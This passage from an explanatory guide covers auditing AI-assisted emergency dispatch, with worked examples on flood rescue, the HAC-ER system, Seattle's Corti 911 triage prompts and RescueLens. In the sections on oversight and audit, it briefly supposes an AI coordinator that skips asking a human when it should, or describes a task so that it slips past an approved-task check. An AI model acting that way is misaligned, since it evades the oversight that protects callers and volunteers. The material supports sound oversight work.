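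More recent evidence is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so an organisation may not be able to tell from a model's explanation why it did or didn't ask. OpenAI, however, reports that training its models in beneficial traits improved their behaviour on unrelated tasks, even when the training covered only one field. Training can improve behaviour on average and still fail in a particular situation such as the chemical leak, where the average improvement would not help the volunteers.

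Trained deference is therefore worth having but isn't enough on its own. Ordinary code should allow only the types of task and conditions on an approved list, and hold everything else for a person to review. That would stop an assignment described as a "chemical leak" even if nobody had foreseen one, but not if the model had described the same assignment as a welfare check in a dry street, so the model's own caution still matters.

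To test whether the system asks a person about unfamiliar cases, the organisation can train it on floods and storms, then try it on chemical leaks and wildfires. Even if the system asks in all 50 unfamiliar cases where it should, its true failure rate could still be about 6%, because a system with that rate would pass the test roughly one time in twenty. On a night with 500 such decisions, a 6% failure rate would mean about 30 assignments sent out that should have waited for a person.

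## Auditing decisions after an incident

Nobody would notice most of those 30 assignments during the flood. Volunteers would knock on a door, find nothing wrong and go home. Only a later check, such as an audit, could show that a person should have decided first. In an audit, someone uses whatever records the organisation stored at the time to compare the decisions with the rules and look for patterns.

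### What to log

Incident records usually show which crew went where, but little about the alternatives. Suppose at 15:06 plan X offers the most expected rescues but leaves household B with a 20% chance of being rescued. Plan Y would raise that chance to 40%. The specification requires the AI coordinator to show the human coordinator both plans. To reconstruct the decision later, an auditor would need a log entry like this one.

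| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information available | Both households' messages, the crews' last positions, the river gauge reading, the time of each, and every estimate the program made from them |
| Options considered | Plans X and Y, any plans the program dropped and why, and the probability of each plan if it drew lots |
| Priorities in force | The version of the specification, with its costs and the 25% minimum |
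| Model | Name, version, settings and instructions |
| Message shown | The exact text and layout, and when it appeared |
| Human reply | "Y", from the duty coordinator, at 15:08 |
| Crews' replies | Crew 1 accepted at 15:09. Crew 2 refused at 15:10 and gave no reason. |
| Outcome | When each boat arrived, what its crew found, and what happened to anyone who waited |

The log should keep the exact message because wording alone can change what people decide, as it did in the crisis line experiment. It should also keep the model's outputs, since a vendor may retire the version that produced them. That happened with ChatGPT Health before other researchers could retest it.

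Leaving a household in the queue is also a decision. If the software creates a log entry only when a crew sets out, the log won't show why a request stayed at the bottom of the list for two hours.

### Tracing information in HAC-ER

A log is more useful if it links each decision to the information behind it. *HAC-ER* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype disaster response system that did this. The system combined reports from the public into a map of likely emergencies, helped operators send drones to check them, and planned tasks for responders on the ground. Each part of the system recorded the provenance of its output, meaning the inputs used and the people or programs involved.

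In one example, a program combined several public reports into a possible target. A drone operator looked at the site and marked it as damaged infrastructure. The planning program then turned the target into a task for responders, and a commander confirmed the plan. An auditor can follow the links from the confirmed plan back to the original reports and see who was responsible at each step.

The links also work forwards. When the drone operator's label proved wrong, the system found everything that depended on it and alerted the commander who had confirmed the plan. In pilot tests, such alerts reached commanders in under a minute. In the flood, marking a bridge as washed away could produce a list of every assignment that relied on the bridge, for recalling crews that night and for the audit afterwards.

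Provenance records have gaps, though. If the human coordinator hears about the bridge by radio and doesn't enter it, the record can't link that information to a decision. HAC-ER's components also reported to the central store only after finishing an activity, so a step that crashed halfway might leave no record.

What responders saw on screen can also affect how an auditor should interpret their replies. When responders tapped to reject a task, HAC-ER's phone app showed a reminder of the deadline and a prompt to confirm, in order to discourage rejection. An acceptance after that prompt is weaker evidence that the responder thought the task was safe, so the log should include the first tap as well as the final answer.

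### The audit, step by step

The auditor starts by replaying the incident, feeding the logged information to the same version of the software one decision at a time and checking whether the same rankings and proposals come out. With an ordinary optimiser, a difference usually means the log is missing something, such as a crew position reported by radio. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor replays each of its decisions several times. If household A's first text gets a low priority in nine runs out of ten, the original ranking was typical. If that happens in only two, the ranking was partly bad luck, and the organisation has an unreliable model.

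Next, the auditor compares the decisions with the version of the specification in force at the time. A short program can check most of the fixed rules, for example that each launch had an approval and a route assessment less than 30 minutes old, or that no one received a third alert. The audit should also cover occasions when the AI coordinator should have asked a question but didn't, because people rarely complain about a question they were never asked.

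A decision can follow every rule and still end badly. One capsize on a trip with an estimated risk of 1 in 200 doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Three capsizes in 100 such trips would suggest that the estimates were too low, because that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if they were right.

The auditor then compares the stated priorities with the ones the AI coordinator's choices imply. The specification treats a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a wasted trip, so when a boat is idle and nobody else is waiting, the coordinator should propose a trip if the chance of a real emergency is at least 5%. Suppose that in such cases it kept boats ashore when the chance was 12% and proposed trips only when it was at least 20%. It was acting as though a missed emergency were only between 4 and about 7 times as bad as a wasted trip. The auditor leaves out cases with a queue,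 because a queue properly raises the threshold.

The program's probabilities may also be wrong. No crew visited the households it gave a 12% chance of being in danger, so someone has to call a sample of them afterwards to find out how many were.

The audit then compares error rates by area, language and disability. Suppose crews found 80 people in serious danger, 20 of whom had sent messages that needed translation. The AI coordinator had at first ranked five of those 20 too low (25%), compared with six of the other 60 (10%). Even if translation made no difference, five or more of the 11 errors would fall in the smaller group about one time in ten. A single flood rarely provides enough cases to tell whether a gap like this is due to chance.

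The auditor can get a clearer answer by resubmitting the same messages with one thing changed, such as the language or a mention of a wheelchair, and comparing the rankings. For spoken calls, this means testing recordings of different speakers. In the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily Bender and Decca Muldowney argue that nobody can be sure speech software works for a community without testing it on all the kinds of speech found there, including regional and second-language accents and speakers of different ages and with different disabilities. These tests miss people who never called, so the auditor also needs door-to-door checks or a survey of the flooded streets.

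Finally, the auditor reviews approvals as well as overrides. Overrides are easy to find because the person and the software disagreed, but when both make the same mistake, the log shows only an approved proposal. Suppose the human coordinator approved 180 proposals and overrode 20, and reviewers find that 12 of the overrides improved the plan. They then check a random 45 of the approvals and find three serious mistakes, which suggests about 12 among all 180. The coordinator therefore caught roughly half of the bad proposals, and an audit of overrides alone would have missed the rest.

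Reviewers should judge each case before learning how it ended or whether the human coordinator approved it. They also need a random sample of the assignments that the AI coordinator sent without asking for approval. They should check the time between each message and its approval, since a person who approves a page of text after three seconds probably hasn't read it.

### What another policy would have achieved

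An audit may suggest a new rule, such as sending the second-nearest crew on routine checks so that the nearest stays free for something worse. Estimating from old logs how a different rule would have performed is called off-policy evaluation. The standard method is inverse-probability weighting:

V = (1/n) Σ [π(aₜ | xₜ) / μ(aₜ | xₜ)] rₜ

Here n is the number of decisions, xₜ is the information available at decision t, aₜ is the action taken, and rₜ is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). μ is the probability of that action under the old rule, and π is its probability under the new rule. V is the estimated success rate under the new rule.

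Suppose the task is to check on residents in dry streets, and a check succeeds if someone reaches the door within half an hour. By day, the old rule sent the second-nearest crew at random 20% of the time. If the new rule always sends that crew, π is 1 and μ is 0.2, so each case in which the second-nearest crew went gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. It represents itself and four similar cases in which the nearest crew went. Those four get a weight of zero, because the new rule never sends the nearest crew. At night, the old rule sent the second-nearest crew half the time, so the weight is 2.

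| | All checks | Second-nearest crew sent | Successes by that crew | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100 | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Night | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 |

The second-nearest crew succeeded in 48 of its 70 checks, or 69%. That figure is too low because the crew did most of its checks at night, when they were harder. The weighted estimate is (18 × 5 + 30 × 2) / 200 = 75%.

Large weights make the estimate less stable. One more failure by day would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for one more at night. The problem grows quickly if decisions affect each other, because the auditor then has to weight the whole sequence. If the old rule had a 20% chance of making each of ten choices the new rule would make, the weight is 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. The method is therefore much better suited to separate welfare checks than to a whole night of boat movements.

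Reweighting logged outcomes to evaluate a different rule fails if the old rule never varied. If the nearest crew always went, the old rule's probability of sending the second-nearest, μ, is zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. More data under the same rule doesn't help, since even 10,000 checks by the nearest crew contain no result for the second-nearest. Human overrides add some variation, but people usually have reasons for them that the log may not show, such as an exhausted crew.

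The specification already requires drawing lots when two plans are within 0.05 expected rescues of each other, which provides a little randomness. Logging those draws takes almost no effort, though the results apply only to near ties. The committee could also allow random choices between crews for low-risk tasks that either could do well, provided it tells the volunteers beforehand, but it shouldn't randomise who crosses fast water. It could instead randomise whether the human coordinator sees the AI's advice, as the Swedish ambulance trial did, and leave the decision to the coordinator.

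A model or simulator can fill some of the gaps, and even a small amount of random variation can correct its mistakes. In what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate, each decision contributes

q + w(r − q)

where q is the predicted success rate of the crew the new rule would send, and w is the same weight as before. Suppose a simulator predicts that the second-nearest crew will succeed in 90% of checks, day or night. That is correct by day. At night, the crew should have had 45 successes in its 50 checks but had only 30. The shortfall of 15, multiplied by the weight of 2 and divided by 200 checks, is 15 points. Subtracting it from 90% gives 75% again, even though the simulator was wrong about the night.

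Without any variation, w is always zero and only the simulator's prediction remains. The auditor can at least check that the simulator reproduces what happened under the old rule, though a simulator that passes could still be wrong about a crew that never went. It also helps to run the simulation with, say, 10%, 30% and 50% of crews refusing. If the new rule does better each time, a small live trial is reasonable.

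### AI prompts on Seattle's 911 calls

Seattle's fire department used AI on live medical calls for years without collecting the information it would have needed for such an audit. As Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, the department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 with Corti, a Danish company whose software could detect cardiac arrest in emergency calls. At first, the department used the AI only to check completed calls. In December 2023, it switched on live prompts. The software now listens to every medical 911 call and suggests that dispatchers transfer some callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line, and its nurses can give advice, arrange a ride to a clinic or order an ambulance.

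According to EMS1, a technology officer in the city government warned in 2019 of bias by accent, disability and race. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that she recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but that her recommendations apparently led to almost no action. The department still started the live prompts without telling callers. By June 2026, the city had not assessed the prompts under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technology that analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice.

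The main published result is an increase in calls transferred to the nurse line. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase, which the department later corrected to 32%. Neither figure measures whether the extra callers were better off. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but they didn't. He still said, "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

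The city can't easily find out what happened to the people it transferred. In 2022, it exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its arrival-time standards and stopped tracking them. That year, Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after dispatchers transferred her. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate that AMR settled in summer 2026. The live prompts began the year after her death, but they now encourage transfers into the same untracked queue.

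The department and Corti reply that people remain in control. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, reported that the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a council committee in September that dispatchers decide whether to transfer each call. Another official had said dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti says it supports trained dispatchers rather than replacing their judgement, and that it may not use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Scoggins also defended the nurse line as a way to cope with a limited number of ambulances. The department has promised to be open about its use of AI from now on.

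These points about responsibility and the use of data are reasonable, but they don't answer the question about outcomes. Transfers rose by 32% even though dispatchers had the final say, so the prompts changed many decisions if Sayre was right about the cause. It is still unknown how many of the additional callers needed an ambulance quickly. The city could find out by hiding the prompts on a random share of calls and following up every caller, including those to whom the nurses later sent an ambulance. It should also compare results by accent, language and disability, especially because Scoggins told the committee that the prompts depend on pace and tone as well as words. The University of Washington is evaluating the program, but officials gave few details at the hearing.

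### Finding recurring faults in volunteers' comments

Replaying one flood can miss small faults that turn up every week, such as a wrong phone number or a gate that is always locked. Volunteers often report these in comments that nobody has time to sort. *RescueLens*, by Raman, Tang and colleagues, describes software for sorting such comments at 412 Food Rescue, which was receiving more than 1,800 a year. Staff read them by hand and kept little formal record of which problems came up most.

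RescueLens uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to look for seven kinds of problem in each comment, including too little food, nobody available to receive it, outdated contact details and bad directions. The instructions for each kind contain guidelines and a few worked examples. The software then ranks donors and recipients by the share of trips that led to a relevant complaint or a rating below the maximum of four. When a comment mentions an error in the directions, the model also drafts a correction.

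The researchers tested it on 125 comments from 2024 that two people had labelled. It caught 97.4% of the comments that reported a problem (about 38 of 39), and 83.3% of its flags were correct, with about eight false alarms. The paper's abstract gives lower figures of 96% and 71%. Either result would suit this job, because staff can quickly dismiss a false alarm. Results for single categories are less certain. Only 28% of the flags for outdated contact details were correct, but the figures imply that the sample contained just one real case.

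412 Food Rescue has used the RescueLens software since May 2025 to analyse more than 1,200 comments. Its ranking let staff concentrate on the 0.5% of donors responsible for over 30% of volunteers' problems. In interviews, staff said the software helped them decide how to spend their time. These are good signs that it is useful, but they don't show whether the problems became rarer.

A volunteer rescue service could sort its comments in the same way, looking for blocked slipways, wrong addresses or messages that understated the water's depth. It would need to set a minimum number of trips per slipway, since a slipway with one trip and one complaint has a problem rate of 100%. A trip without a comment may still have gone badly. The food rescue database has comments for about 7% of trips, and volunteers who quit after a bad experience may never leave one. Any comment about danger, such as a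 boat that nearly capsized, should go straight to a person, even if nobody else has reported the same problem.

### Privacy and independence

A complete log records people's illnesses, which houses are empty and where volunteers went. The organisation should replace names with codes, store the key to those codes separately and record who opens each file. It can usually delete audio and exact locations once any complaint is settled and the legal minimum period has passed, even if it keeps the record of the decision for longer. Supervisors shouldn't be able to look up who refused a task.

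Deleting too much can make mistakes impossible to trace. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* covers a separate pilot in which Corti's software transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software and don't use it if they object, a greater protection than 911 callers were offered. Crews correct the transcript and copy the relevant parts into the medical record, and Corti's copy is due to be deleted after processing. If a drug name in the record turns out to be wrong, an auditor without the transcript may be unable to tell whether the software transcribed it wrongly or a paramedic mistyped it. Keeping a small random sample of transcripts for longer, with patients' consent, would be a reasonable compromise.

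To test for unfair treatment, the auditor also needs to know which callers were disabled or spoke another language, but the specification forbids using most of that information to rank callers. A voluntary survey after the flood can supply it, as long as the answers go only to the auditor and never into the AI coordinator's data.

The human coordinator and the software's developer should both give evidence to the audit, but neither should run it. The coordinator would be judging their own decisions, and the developer has a product to sell. In Seattle's transcription pilot, Corti and the department will analyse the results together, which may well improve the software but isn't an independent evaluation.

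Seattle has people who could carry out such an audit. Garcia (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, examined the fire department's dispatch software for the Office of City Auditor. According to the local news site The Urbanist, the city's AI policy also requires staff to complete a racial equity review before using AI in a new way, but that review can't replace a later audit of what happened.

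A small volunteer group can't afford a city auditor. It could exchange audits with a group in another valley whose members understand boats and didn't take part in the flood response. A resident and a volunteer should help choose the questions, and the group should publish the findings without personal details.

The auditor also needs a right to the records, including those that contractors hold. In Seattle, the chair of the council's public safety committee wants the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that the nurse line orders. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and the city can't change the terms before it expires unless the company agrees. An organisation buying an AI coordinator should write access to logs, old model versions and outcome data into the contract before signing.
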